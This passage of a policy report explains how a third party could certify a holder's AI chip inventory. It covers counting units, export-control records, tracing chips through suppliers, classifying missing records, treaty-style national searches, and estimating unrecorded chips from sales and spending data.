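# Third-party certification of AI compute holdings when records are incomplete

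## What a certificate of compute holdings states and who could issue one

A certificate of compute holdings is a signed statement by a third party of how much AI computing hardware a named holder has on a stated date. The holder may be a company, an institution or a state. The third party, called the certifier, may be a registrar, an auditor or a government official. The relying party is anyone who acts on the certificate, such as a regulator deciding on a licence or a bank that has lent money against the hardware.

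As of late 2026, no accredited scheme for issuing certificates of compute holdings appears to exist, so an issuer has to borrow methods. Some come from researchers' proposals for AI chips, most of which have not been tried at any scale. The rest are established practice in financial audit, emissions reporting and arms control, where people have long had to attest to quantities they could not fully document.

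The hardware in question is mainly AI chips, which are processors that do very many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Training or running a large AI model consists mostly of these operations. AI chips developed from graphics processing units, and people still call them GPUs. The usual point of reference is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 and typically sits in a server with seven others. Data centre operators stack the servers in racks and connect them with fast cables so that thousands of chips can work on one job, as a cluster. Each chip has its own serial number, which makes a detailed inventory possible.

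### Why outsiders want to count chips

Governments that want some control over who can build powerful AI tend to start with the chips, because chips are harder to hide than a trained model, which is a file that anyone with access can copy quickly. Chips are bulky and expensive once assembled into servers, a handful of companies design nearly all of the advanced ones, and a leading AI developer needs tens of thousands.

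This has gone furthest in export control. The United States limits who may receive advanced chips, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the limits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) surveys checks that BIS could introduce within about a year. It starts from the problem that, once chips have been exported, the buyer can resell them, pass them on or build them into a larger cluster. To notice that chips have gone missing, someone has to know how many should be in a place and how many are there.

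A company can also use chips it doesn't possess by renting computing power from another continent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5, a US list of restricted countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. Data centres that were already providing such access have 90 days from that date to obtain a licence.

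Under export control, a missing chip is a warning that somebody has smuggled it out, but treaty drafters worry about chips that nobody ever declared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that wants states to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement that covers chip clusters above a very small size. Parties to such an agreement would have to trust that no rival holds undeclared chips.

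### Two units for adding up different chips

If a holder has three models of chip, the total number of chips is not a useful measure, because one new chip may do as much computation as several old ones. Certifiers can choose between two units.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure in US export rules. For a given chip, take the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, and multiply it by the length in bits of the numbers on which the chip operates:

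TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest product of speed and bit length. The fastest version of the H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that "aggregate TPP" is the sum of the TPPs of all the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group.

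A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak 8-bit computing speed divided by that of the H100. Nvidia's older A100 performs up to 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 up to 1,979 trillion, so an A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100. A hall with 1,000 A100s holds about 315 H100-equivalents.

The units agree for these two chips, since the A100's TPP is 4,992, again about 0.32 of the H100's. They disagree for chips whose best score is at some other bit length, such as old models without fast 8-bit circuits or new ones with especially fast 4-bit circuits. Both units also leave out memory and networking, which heavily affect a cluster's useful output. The units are conventions for adding up chips, and a certificate that gives only a converted total omits the information needed to convert it differently.

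Even the name "H100" is too imprecise for an inventory, because Nvidia also sold the chip on a plug-in card that reaches roughly three quarters of the speed, with a TPP of about 12,100. An inventory line reading "1,000 H100" could therefore mean 15.8 million TPP or 12.1 million. Recording the exact product version beside each serial number easily removes this ambiguity.

### Who could sign

A certificate from a registrar would be a signed extract from its list of chips and their owners. In the proposals for AI chip registries, makers and sellers would report each chip's serial number and first owner, and later owners would report each transfer. Because the registrar hears from both sides of a sale, it could keep a continuous record of ownership. But it learns only what people file, and has no right to enter a building unless a statute grants one. A registry that opens in 2027 would also start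 without records of the millions of chips sold before then. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a chip registry with random inspections in a 2023 working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. No government is known to run a registry for AI chips.

An auditor works under a contract, usually with the holder, and has the access that the contract gives. This can include purchase files, the equipment database, the racks, and the staff who installed them. An auditor cannot compel a reseller in another country to disclose its records, and when a holder refuses a request, the auditor can only refuse to sign or sign with qualifications. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit independent auditors to carry out export checks, and they note that no such accreditation system exists yet.

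Officials' powers come from law. BIS can demand export documents, and it already holds licence applications and the electronic filings that exporters make before each shipment. Only BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can see those filings, so an outside auditor would have access only if BIS built a way of sharing them, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. American officials have less power to inspect a company's books or premises abroad, where they depend on the host government's cooperation. An inspector under a treaty would have whatever rights the treaty granted.

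Officials are also limited by staffing. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald judge that even this would not fully close the gap between the agency's resources and its task. They conclude that the most workable checks rely on private firms alongside BIS. They also list the exporting company as a possible verifier, but it seems the weakest choice for a certificate of holdings, because an exporter hoping for another order has a reason not to find problems. On this evidence, the most likely early certificate would be signed by an auditor and rest partly on data that only an official can release.

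### What holders and sellers must already disclose

The closest thing to a holdings report in US rules was the reporting required under the Data Center Validated End User authorisation. A data centre operator that passed a review could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment, but had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald point out that ordinary export recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs, and suggest that BIS extend this requirement to other recipients.

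The Data Center Validated End User authorisation seems to have ended when BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. That rule, issued in January 2025 and never enforced, had divided the programme into a universal and a national version, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) both state that the withdrawal removed the authorisation. National Law Review (2026) agrees and adds that the older, wider general validated end-user programme remains. These are lawyers' readings of a new rule, though they match one another. If they are right, a certifier can still ask a formerly validated data centre for its old logs, but should not expect any that run past November 2026.

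The same rule introduced monthly reports to BIS. Shipments of controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. For those exempt shipments, according to National Law Review, the supplier must report the parties and their parent companies, the destination, any further end users, the product name and stock code, the TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports would be excellent evidence for a certifier, but they go to BIS and not to auditors. They also cover transactions, not current holdings, so a chip that arrived in December would remain in that month's report even if it burned out in March.

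Malaysia may go further, under a plan reported on 12 November and described in Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), by requiring data centre applicants to disclose their operators, locations and number of GPUs. Twelve days later, The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported a narrower version from the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, which would cover only GPUs that fall under US export controls. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data centre bill to parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. A Malaysian declaration would still be the holder's own statement, and somebody else would have to check it before it could support a certificate. Under the narrower version, it would also omit weaker chips and any chips beyond the reach of US law.

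Independent laboratories already have a formal role in the chip trade. Under Federal Register (2026), BIS licenses certain chip exports to China only if a qualified independent laboratory reviews every shipment before it leaves the United States and confirms the goods' technical capabilities. The laboratory is not asked to determine how many such chips the Chinese buyer then holds. The rule is still a useful precedent because it shows that BIS is willing to make an export depend on a third party's finding.

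### An invented operator

A hypothetical data centre company wants a certificate of its compute holdings as of 30 June 2026. Its inventory lists 30,000 H100s by serial number, in two halls. The company also has a third hall, which it acquired when it bought a failed company whose purchase files are lost.

The 30,000 chips start as recorded entries, meaning that only the holder's own documents support them. A recorded entry becomes a verified entry once the certifier confirms it with evidence that the holder does not control. This evidence could be the maker's shipping record, a serial number that the certifier read off the machine in person, or attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key built into it. The invented operator has no records to confirm for the third hall, so any quantity the certifier infers for it is an estimated entry.

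Counting the chips in the third hall would show only how many are there now. The company could have bought twice as many and sold or moved the rest before it failed. The count also wouldn't show who owns the chips, since a company in trouble may well have leased them or pledged them to a creditor.

Auditors distinguish between existence, meaning that everything on the list is really there, and completeness, meaning that everything there is on the list. Existence is easier to test, because the certifier can pick entries from the list and look for the chips. Testing completeness requires evidence from outside the list. For example, the certifier can work out from supply records what the holder should have and compare that with the count. The gap that remains is the unexplained difference. The main risk concerns existence in the invented operator's first two halls and completeness in the third.

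### Settling what counts as a holding

The parties have to settle several choices before the work starts. If they wait until the end, the holder will be tempted to pick whichever definition gives the number it wants.

Rights over a chip are often split between several parties. Mondaq gives this as the reason for dividing the validated end-user programme in 2025: one party may own the building, another guard it, another own the computing equipment, another run the digital security, and another use the chips. Suppose a finance company owns 1,000 H100s and leases them to a cloud firm, which keeps them in a landlord's building and rents them out to a laboratory. Each of the four could obtain a truthful certificate for 1,000 chips, and a regulator who added up the certificates would count 4,000. If each instead defined its holdings to exclude these chips, the total would be zero. A certificate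 therefore has to state whether it covers chips owned, operated or rented. It should list chips held on any other basis separately, by serial number, so that a reader can spot the overlap.

What a certificate should count depends on its purpose. A lender cares about ownership, but the US rule of November 2026 is based on access. WilmerHale explains that the rule counts the computing power restricted companies receive, whatever the size of the data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s and no such customers is below the threshold, while one that rents 800 H100s to a single Chinese company is above it. In either case, BIS can learn almost nothing from a certificate of total holdings unless it also breaks the total down by customer. That breakdown may be hard to get, because firms that only house other people's servers may have little idea who ultimately uses them, according to Royce Tan, an analyst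 at MBSB Research quoted in The Straits Times.

**Installed, stored or broken.** A chip in a warehouse gives nobody access to computing power today, so it adds nothing to a figure for the US rule. Under a treaty that caps holdings, the other side would worry about that chip because its owner could install it within days. When a maker replaces a broken chip under warranty, the replacement has a new serial number, so the inventory will count one chip too many unless someone removes the old number. A sensible default is to count chips in all three states, show each state on its own line, and remove a broken chip only with proof that it was returned or destroyed.

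A certificate describes an operator's compute holdings on a single cut-off date. Chips in transit on that date need a rule, and financial audit assigns goods to whoever owned them at midnight under the terms of the sale, regardless of where they were. The date also limits what a relying party may conclude. The invented operator's cut-off of 30 June 2026 falls 142 days before the US rule took effect, and a data centre can fill or empty a hall in that time. According to National Law Review, a later change in who uses the chips can itself require a licence under the rule, and a certificate with a June cut-off could not show that change.

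**The smallest cluster.** Counting every AI chip in a large company, including those in desktop workstations, would take more work than the answer is worth, so certifiers need a threshold for which clusters to count. MIRI's draft treaty sets its threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. Two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers stay within that limit, but one more chip would exceed it. A company could exploit such a threshold by splitting up its chips. A hundred separate groups of 16 hold 1,600 H100s, and none would appear on the certificate. To address this, the US rule adds up "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight describe as separate sites whose network connections let them work as a single pool. A certifier can similarly treat machines as one cluster if they can share a job, and can also list the estimated total of everything too small to count individually.

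### Floor, ceiling or best estimate

A certificate can give a floor ("at least 30,000 chips"), a ceiling ("no more than 30,000") or a best estimate, and each calls for different work. For a floor, the certifier mostly has to confirm that chips exist, one after another, and may stop when the total is high enough. A ceiling requires the certifier to give grounds for believing that the holder has no chips beyond those counted. A best estimate suits planning and statistics but is a poor basis for enforcing a limit, because the true figure may well lie on the wrong side of the limit.

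Whether a relying party needs a floor or a ceiling depends on which error it fears. A bank that holds chips as security wants a floor, as does an export officer who suspects that chips have left the building. A treaty partner wants a ceiling, as does a supplier to a foreign data centre under the US rule, who has to be confident that restricted companies get no more than the permitted amount. According to Holland & Knight, if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the authorities will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. In National Law Review's milder reading, a refusal is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, suppliers now have a reason to ask for evidence that nobody asked for before, though a certificate of holdings could supply only the part that concerns hardware.

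The tolerance for the certified figure, which auditors call materiality, is the largest error that would not change a relying party's decision. The tolerance therefore depends entirely on what that decision is.

The US licence threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP. At 15,832 TPP each, 757 H100s stay under it and 758 exceed it. (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a rounder figure of about 750, citing the technology site TechCrunch.) How accurate a certifier's count must be depends on how close the holding is to the threshold. Suppose a data centre rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company. The certifier can miss 57 chips, about 8 per cent, without changing the answer. If the contract is for 750 chips, the tolerance shrinks to seven, or roughly 1 per cent. If it is for 5,000, the certifier could overcount by more than 4,000 and the data centre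 would still need a licence.

MIRI's threshold is far stricter. A hidden cluster of 17 H100s would contradict a declaration that no others exist, and 17 chips are less than 0.06 per cent of the hypothetical operator's list. No inventory of 30,000 machines is that accurate, so a certifier working for such a treaty would have to search for undeclared sites that could hold a cluster rather than rely on the total.

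A flat percentage is a poor way to set the tolerance for error in a certificate. Financial auditors often start from a rule of thumb of 5 per cent of profit. Five per cent of 30,000 H100s is 1,500 chips, nearly twice the threshold in the US rule, so a certifier who used the same percentage could sign a figure that was "materially correct" and still miss a customer whose chips required a licence. The holder, the certifier and the expected relying party should instead agree on a tolerance in chips at the start, because it also determines how many entries the certifier has to check.

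The thresholds may change. The US rule is an interim one, open for comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster name the threshold and the method of adding up sites as points on which industry should consider commenting. WilmerHale doubt that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the legal authority for all of the rule, since the agency used to advise that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules, and a bill to extend its powers has not passed. The limit has already changed once on paper. The Diffusion Rule would have let a recipient take 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, about 1,700 H100s. The preamble to the BIS rule also refers to "companies" in one passage and "an entity" in another, which leaves some doubt whether two customers with 500 H100s each are counted together, and so exceed the threshold, or separately, and so fall below it. If any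 of this changes, a relying party can redo the sum from a certificate that lists chips by exact model, site and customer, but not from one that states only "below the threshold".

If the certifier can verify the invented operator's listed chips, it could sign a floor of "at least 30,000 H100s on 30 June 2026" without opening the third hall, and a lender might want nothing more. A ceiling is harder to certify because it must count whatever the failed company bought, including anything that has left the hall but still belongs to the operator, and the files that would have given the number are gone. The seller, the shipper, the customs office and the liquidator may still have their own files, since each had reasons to keep them.

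## Tracing the records and finding what is missing

An AI chip usually changes hands several times between the factory and the rack, and each sale leaves records with both the buyer and the seller. When a holder has lost its copy, the certifier can often get the other party's. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors check exports by drawing a random sample of chips and following each through contracts, shipping papers and intake records. Certification schemes for sustainable commodities already trace goods this way.

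They rate the method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures. They think it would work on its own only against actors of low to moderate sophistication. A certifier's job may be easier than an export inspector's, depending on what the certificate is for. A holder that wants to show its bank it has at least 30,000 chips will help to find the papers, but one that has to prove it owns no more than 30,000 has less reason to help.

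### From the maker to the rack

Tracing starts with the manufacturer's record of a chip's serial number, exact product version and first buyer. Nvidia makes most AI chips, and its record is the best documentary evidence that a given chip exists. That record often doesn't show which company runs the chip, because Nvidia typically sells to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo.

Once the builder has put the chips into servers, most records count servers rather than chips. The hypothetical operator's 30,000 H100s would fill 3,750 ordinary eight-chip servers, but an invoice for 3,750 servers supports that figure only if every server has all eight chips. To check this, the certifier needs the builder's build record, which lists the chips' serial numbers under each server's serial number. This record is worth requesting early because firms further down the supply chain have little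 reason to keep a copy.

Some servers go straight to the user. Others pass through a distributor and then a reseller, and this is where the records most often have gaps. Avellar and Grunewald name three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, which rarely sell to end customers. The resellers are smaller, far more numerous and spread around the world. Each knows whom it sold to but not necessarily where the goods went next. Following every chip through this network would take an auditor into many jurisdictions, so Avellar and Grunewald exclude indirect sales from their proposed check. Large orders are sometimes easier to trace. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, report that the buyer, the server builder and Nvidia often negotiate these orders together, so Nvidia may know the intended customer even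 when it sold the chips to someone else.

Each document for a shipment proves something different. A purchase order shows what the buyer asked for, and a commercial invoice shows what the seller charged for. An air waybill, or a bill of lading for sea freight, shows that a carrier accepted packages with a certain description. But the carrier doesn't normally open them, and Chinese chip sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys. The carrier's tracking data show where the packages went. The warehouse's receiving report is the only one of these records in which someone at the destination confirms the quantity. After that, the holder's equipment database lists the rack each server is in, but a later repair, move or resale may go unrecorded.

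Documents from the holder's own files show only that the holder recorded the chips. Even an invoice that the supplier sends directly to the certifier confirms only delivery, so the certifier still needs reason to believe that the chips stayed.

### Why export filings do not show present stock

Like the new monthly reports to BIS, the electronic filings that exporters make before each shipment show cumulative shipments rather than what is on site, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. If a company imports 10,000 chips and resells 4,000, the filings still total 10,000. The total can also be too low. A server sent directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia never passes through the United States, so it need not appear in the filings, even when US export rules apply to it.

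The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, so they can't fill the gap. *EAR Part 762*, the relevant part of the US export regulations, covers exports and any known re-export or diversion. BIS's *Records to be retained* lists papers such as contracts, correspondence and books of account. The wording that BIS publishes requires people to keep the listed records they have "made or obtained", so a company that never wrote an inventory has no inventory to keep.

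Firms can also lawfully destroy old records. e-CFR's *Period of retention*, a 2011 copy of the rule, requires firms to keep records for five years after the latest of several events, including the export and any known re-export. Stony Brook University's *What records are required to be kept?*, a later summary, gives the same period. If an A100 left the United States in spring 2021 and the exporter knew of no later event, the exporter could have shredded the file before the invented operator's cut-off date of 30 June 2026. Files on the newer H100s should still exist.

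C.H. Robinson, a freight company, quotes a separate rule that lets the Census Bureau, the customs service and BIS demand invoices, orders and packing lists from every party to an export for five years. An official from one of these agencies who joins the certification work can therefore demand records that a private auditor can only request.

### Testing the list in both directions

To test whether the listed chips exist, the certifier can trace entries from the list to the machines themselves and to documents in other parties' files. But all 30,000 of the hypothetical operator's entries could pass this test while another 2,000 chips run in an unlisted building, and a larger sample from the same list would not reveal them.

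To test whether the inventory is complete, the certifier can pick a machine on site, read its serial number and look it up. This check catches unlisted chips only in buildings that the certifier knows about and enters. A supplier's shipping records also cover chips that the holder sent elsewhere. The serial number of every chip the supplier shipped should appear either in the inventory or in a record of sale, return or destruction.

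This second test still misses purchases from suppliers nobody has mentioned. Identifying suppliers from the holder's bank payments is therefore safer than asking the holder for their names. The certifier should also write to suppliers that seem to have sold the holder very little, since omitting a purchase from the records makes a supplier look smaller.

### Asking suppliers, landlords, lenders and insurers

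An external confirmation is a written answer that a financial auditor gets directly from an outside party, and International Standard on Auditing 505 governs how auditors obtain one. *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023) is a draft of the British version by the FRC, the UK's audit regulator. The standard deals with financial statements, so certifiers would have to adapt it to use it for chips.

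External confirmation mainly requires the auditor to control the exchange. The certifier would decide what to ask and whom, check the address, send the request and receive the answer directly, so that the holder cannot alter it. ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, guidance from an accountants' institute, recommends writing to a named individual who knows the facts. That person may refuse to answer without the holder's authorisation, so enclosing a signed authorisation helps.

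A supplier asked to confirm a shipment of 30,000 H100s may sign the letter without looking anything up. The FRC's draft suggests leaving the figure blank for the supplier to fill in, and it accepts that fewer people will reply because this is more work. It prohibits requests that need an answer only if the recipient disagrees, under which an unopened letter would look the same as agreement.

The useful question depends on who is answering:

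- A supplier can list the serial numbers that it shipped, took back or replaced under warranty. It can also confirm that there is no side agreement, such as a promise to pass the chips on to someone else.
- A landlord knows how much space and electrical power the holder rents, and at which addresses. One of those addresses may be missing from the inventory.
- A lender should have a schedule of the chips pledged to it, and an insurer should have a declared value for each site. These are worth comparing, because a borrower gains by overstating its equipment and a policyholder can save on premiums by understating it.

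The draft also counts direct access to a third party's records through a web portal as confirmation, but warns that this may not provide evidence of completeness. A supplier's portal that shows only the holder's own account would omit anything a subsidiary bought under another name.

The certifier should not treat an unanswered request as agreement or as a quantity of zero. The draft allows the auditor to check the address and send a second request, and it requires other procedures for every request that stays unanswered. For money owed to suppliers, it suggests looking at later payments, correspondence from third parties and notes of goods received, all of which also work for chips. Sometimes only a reply provides enough evidence, and an auditor who does not get one has to consider what that means for the opinion. This may be true of the invented operator's third hall, because the purchase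 files that could have replaced a reply are gone. The draft also treats far fewer or far more replies than expected as a possible sign of fraud.

The holder may also forbid the certifier to contact someone, often citing a legal dispute or a negotiation with that party. The draft requires the auditor to look for evidence that the reason is genuine. If it isn't, the auditor has to inform the people who oversee the company's management and reconsider the opinion.

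### Classifying the gaps by cause

Two holders that each lack papers for 1,000 chips may need different treatment if one never kept the papers and the other bought from smugglers. The certifier should therefore record the probable cause of each gap before trying to fill it.

Sometimes the missing records were never kept. Some holders track servers but not the chips inside them, and some small resellers don't write down serial numbers at all. In these cases, further requests for old records are a waste of time. The holder can start a proper log from a fresh count, but that log won't show what the holder owned two years ago.

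If a record has been lost, somebody else probably has a copy. Besides the supplier, the certifier can ask the carrier, the customs broker, the bank that made the payment and the holder's previous auditor. It should start with whoever's retention period ends soonest.

**Inherited through a takeover.** The invented operator's third hall is an example. Suppliers will have filed the purchases under the failed company's name, so they may truthfully report no sales to the present owner. The certifier needs every former name and address of the business, and probably a letter of authority from the liquidator. The sale contract may include a schedule of equipment. Creditors' claims are another good source, since a leasing company that wants its chips back will usually have listed them.

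**When an uncooperative third party has the record**, the difficulty is compelling its release. The compute holder may have a contractual right to it, or an official may have the legal power to demand it. If neither does, the certifier can look for the information elsewhere. For example, if a reseller refuses to answer, its distributor can say how much it supplied to the reseller, and the compute holder's bank can show what the compute holder paid.

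Some records are withheld as secret. A state may refuse to describe a military cluster, and a cloud company may have promised a customer confidentiality. A certifier with security clearance could read the records and report only a total. If the state won't allow even that, the certifier has to identify the exclusion in the certificate, or readers will assume the figure covers everything.

**Records may be missing because the chips were smuggled.** The papers that do exist may still look perfect. A shell company can have a genuine invoice and waybill and a signed receiving report for chips that it intends to ship elsewhere the following month. More documents from the same parties would add little, so the certifier needs evidence from people outside the transaction, such as investigators, informants or the authorities in the country where the chips ended up.

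The pattern of gaps can help identify their cause. Lost papers tend to come from one office or one period, such as the months before a computer system failed. Gaps that all involve the same newly founded reseller are more suspicious.

### Accounting for a whole state

No state has purchase records for all the chips within its borders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the full MIRI draft treaty, whose Appendix D is a plan for finding these chips. The appendix rates eleven sources of information by how useful they would be for finding clusters of different sizes. The table below lists the sources it rates "very useful" to a state searching its own territory, and shows how long each cluster would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold above which the treaty would ban a training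 run.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the limit | Deadline for registering | Very useful sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Mandatory reporting, supply records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Mandatory reporting, supply records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, payments for surrendered chips, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
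| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Mandatory reporting, payments for surrendered chips, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

The deadlines closely follow the second column, so the authorities would find most clusters at about the time those clusters could first have broken the limit. On day 1, staff would go to the largest data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. By day 10, investigators would have worked through server vendors' sales records and interviewed people who build and maintain data centres. By day 100, they would have reached start-ups and research organisations, and they would have until year 2 to find clusters of 16 to 100.

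Scher and colleagues assume in their timetable that governments already monitor where clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents are before the treaty takes effect. A government that hadn't done this could hardly meet the first two deadlines. The plan also relies on chips being concentrated in a few very large sites, so that most chips would be registered within days even though most clusters would not. An early certificate could therefore give a reasonably good lower bound on a state's holdings, but an upper bound would have to wait until the search for small clusters was over.

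A foreign government checking the declaration would rely on other sources. For this purpose, Scher and colleagues rate electricity data as very useful for the two largest sizes, and whistleblowers as very useful for every size down to 16. They also suggest inspecting aluminium smelters, which use as much power as a large data centre, to check that none has been converted into a data centre.

The treaty drafters' rating of supply records is harder to follow. For clusters of 100 and 16, they call these records very useful to foreign inspectors but only somewhat useful to the state itself, although they expect the state to have the complete records and the inspectors to see samples. All the ratings are the drafters' own judgement, and no state has tried the plan.

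### A census and a register

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that makers seal a small security processor in with each future AI chip, so that the chip's owner could prove to others how it has been used. Chips already in service have no such processor, and large stocks of them could undermine any agreement that relied on it. Aarne and Petrie therefore also propose a census of existing chips, which would draw on chip makers' records and any registers that governments have by then. Inspectors would later visit registered owners at random to check that they still control their chips.

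They expect a census to achieve very high coverage with relatively little effort, since a small number of multinational companies own the vast majority of these chips, keep them in a limited number of large data centres and are subject to export record-keeping rules. They consider perfect coverage very difficult, partly because a government could make companies falsify their records. Still, they think a census could reduce the unaccounted-for computing power to about the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics cards.

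The argument from record-keeping is the weakest of the three. Export rules would give the census takers records of transactions, but owners would still have to declare what they hold today. The other two are stronger because a few dozen companies with good equipment databases could quickly declare most of the world's AI chips.

A permanent register would save the next certifier from starting again. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose two in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. For the first, chipmakers would report production volumes and sales, and inspectors would compare the reports with factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large buyers. The second would list each chip's serial number, owner and declared use. They admit this would be demanding, since factories produce millions of easily portable chips every year. For a certifier, the comparison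 with outside records matters more than the database, because a register based only on owners' filings is no more reliable than the owners' own lists.

Grunewald and Fist propose a simpler version, which they believe BIS could introduce under its existing powers. Anyone who transferred more than 100 controlled items to a foreign owner or location would have to notify BIS within a month. The export category they use covers whole computers, so a seller could transfer 100 eight-chip servers without reporting them. Those servers could hold 800 H100s, more than the 757 that fit under the US licence threshold of November 2026. A smuggler could also avoid reporting a larger order by splitting it.

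### Does a concentrated supply chain make completeness achievable?

Most of these proposals assume that chips are traceable because so few companies make them. Grunewald and Fist put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 per cent. With the records of Nvidia and a few competitors, an investigator could work out fairly precisely how many advanced chips exist and who first bought them.

A certificate of holdings depends on who has the chips now. Few firms are at the top of the supply chain, but each resale spreads the chips more widely, and those firms have limited reasons to track later sales. Grunewald and Fist explain that under US law an exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully, so a company is safest if it does the required checks and learns nothing more. They conclude that chip firms often don't know where their products end up.

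The news site The Information reported a case that shows how little the documents can reveal. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre in case Nvidia sent someone to check. The chips stayed there for some weeks and then went to China. A certifier who visited in those weeks could have matched every serial number to a genuine delivery and accurately certified that 2,400 chips were in Malaysia. That certificate would have helped the smugglers, and it would have been useless within a month.

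This is a significant problem if Scher and colleagues are right that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A census that missed that many chips would fall well short of what Aarne and Petrie hope for. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that even a secret state programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That would help an investigator notice that chips are missing from the legal market, but not find out who has them.

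Concentration therefore helps most with the holders that need it least. A large company that buys directly from Nvidia or a major server builder can get a nearly complete list from two or three suppliers. For a company that bought through resellers, or a state with an active black market, makers' records provide only a total to compare with the count, and some of the difference will remain unexplained.

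In the invented operator's case, if the failed company bought its servers from a major builder, a single reply from that builder might restore the purchase list for the third hall. If it bought them from resellers that have since closed, the certifier will have a few waybills, some bank payments and perhaps a creditor's schedule, and must infer the rest.

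## Estimating the missing entries

A certifier can estimate the number of chips in a data hall without purchase files, but the available methods measure different things. Sales and spending data show how many chips a company bought, while electricity and cooling data show how many are running or could run. If the company has resold some of its chips, the two kinds of estimate can differ widely and both be correct.

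### Sharing out known sales

For a state or a very large company, the certifier can start from the total number of chips sold and work out the holder's part of it:

chips bought = total chips sold × holder's share of sales

The best-documented example is Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its AI Chip Owners explorer, a public database of who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates Nvidia's total chip sales from the company's revenue and estimated average prices, a method explained in the *Methodology* for its chip sales data. Nvidia has told investors several times that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue. These are the hyperscalers, the companies that build data centres on the largest scale. Financial analysts have estimated each one's share, and Epoch AI's rounded averages for 2024 are 21 per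 cent of data centre revenue for Microsoft, 11 for Meta and 8 each for Amazon and Google.

The biggest customers' share of revenue slightly understates their share of chips, because they pay less per chip. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, they receive (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as they would at the average price. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5 and 10 per cent, that adds 3 to 6 per cent to their chip count.

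The holder's share is usually the weakest input. Epoch AI estimates Meta's share of AMD's 2025 sales at 50 per cent, with a range of 30 to 60, by extrapolating from one research firm's figures for 2024. The mix of chip models also matters. When Epoch AI revised its model of Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs, their estimated computing power rose by 36 per cent but their estimated number by only about 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the sales data. A certifier can therefore have nearly the right number of chips and still report a total in H100-equivalents that is far from correct.

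Timing adds a further error. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a server builder. The chips may not start running in a data centre until weeks or months later, so sales up to a given date can include chips that are not yet installed.

None of this helps with the invented operator's third hall, because no analyst publishes market shares for a buyer as small as the failed company. Epoch AI would count it under "Other".

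### Dividing spending by price

If bank statements or company accounts show what the holder paid, the certifier can try a simple division:

chips bought = spending on AI hardware ÷ price per chip

The spending figure often covers more than chips. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for a data centre in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI points out that racks of these chips, networking included, typically cost less than $50,000 per chip, or about $20 billion for 400,000. A certifier who knew only the $40 billion total and the $50,000 price per chip would have estimated 800,000 chips, twice the reported number. Epoch AI suspects that the money also covers a later expansion or equipment other than computers.

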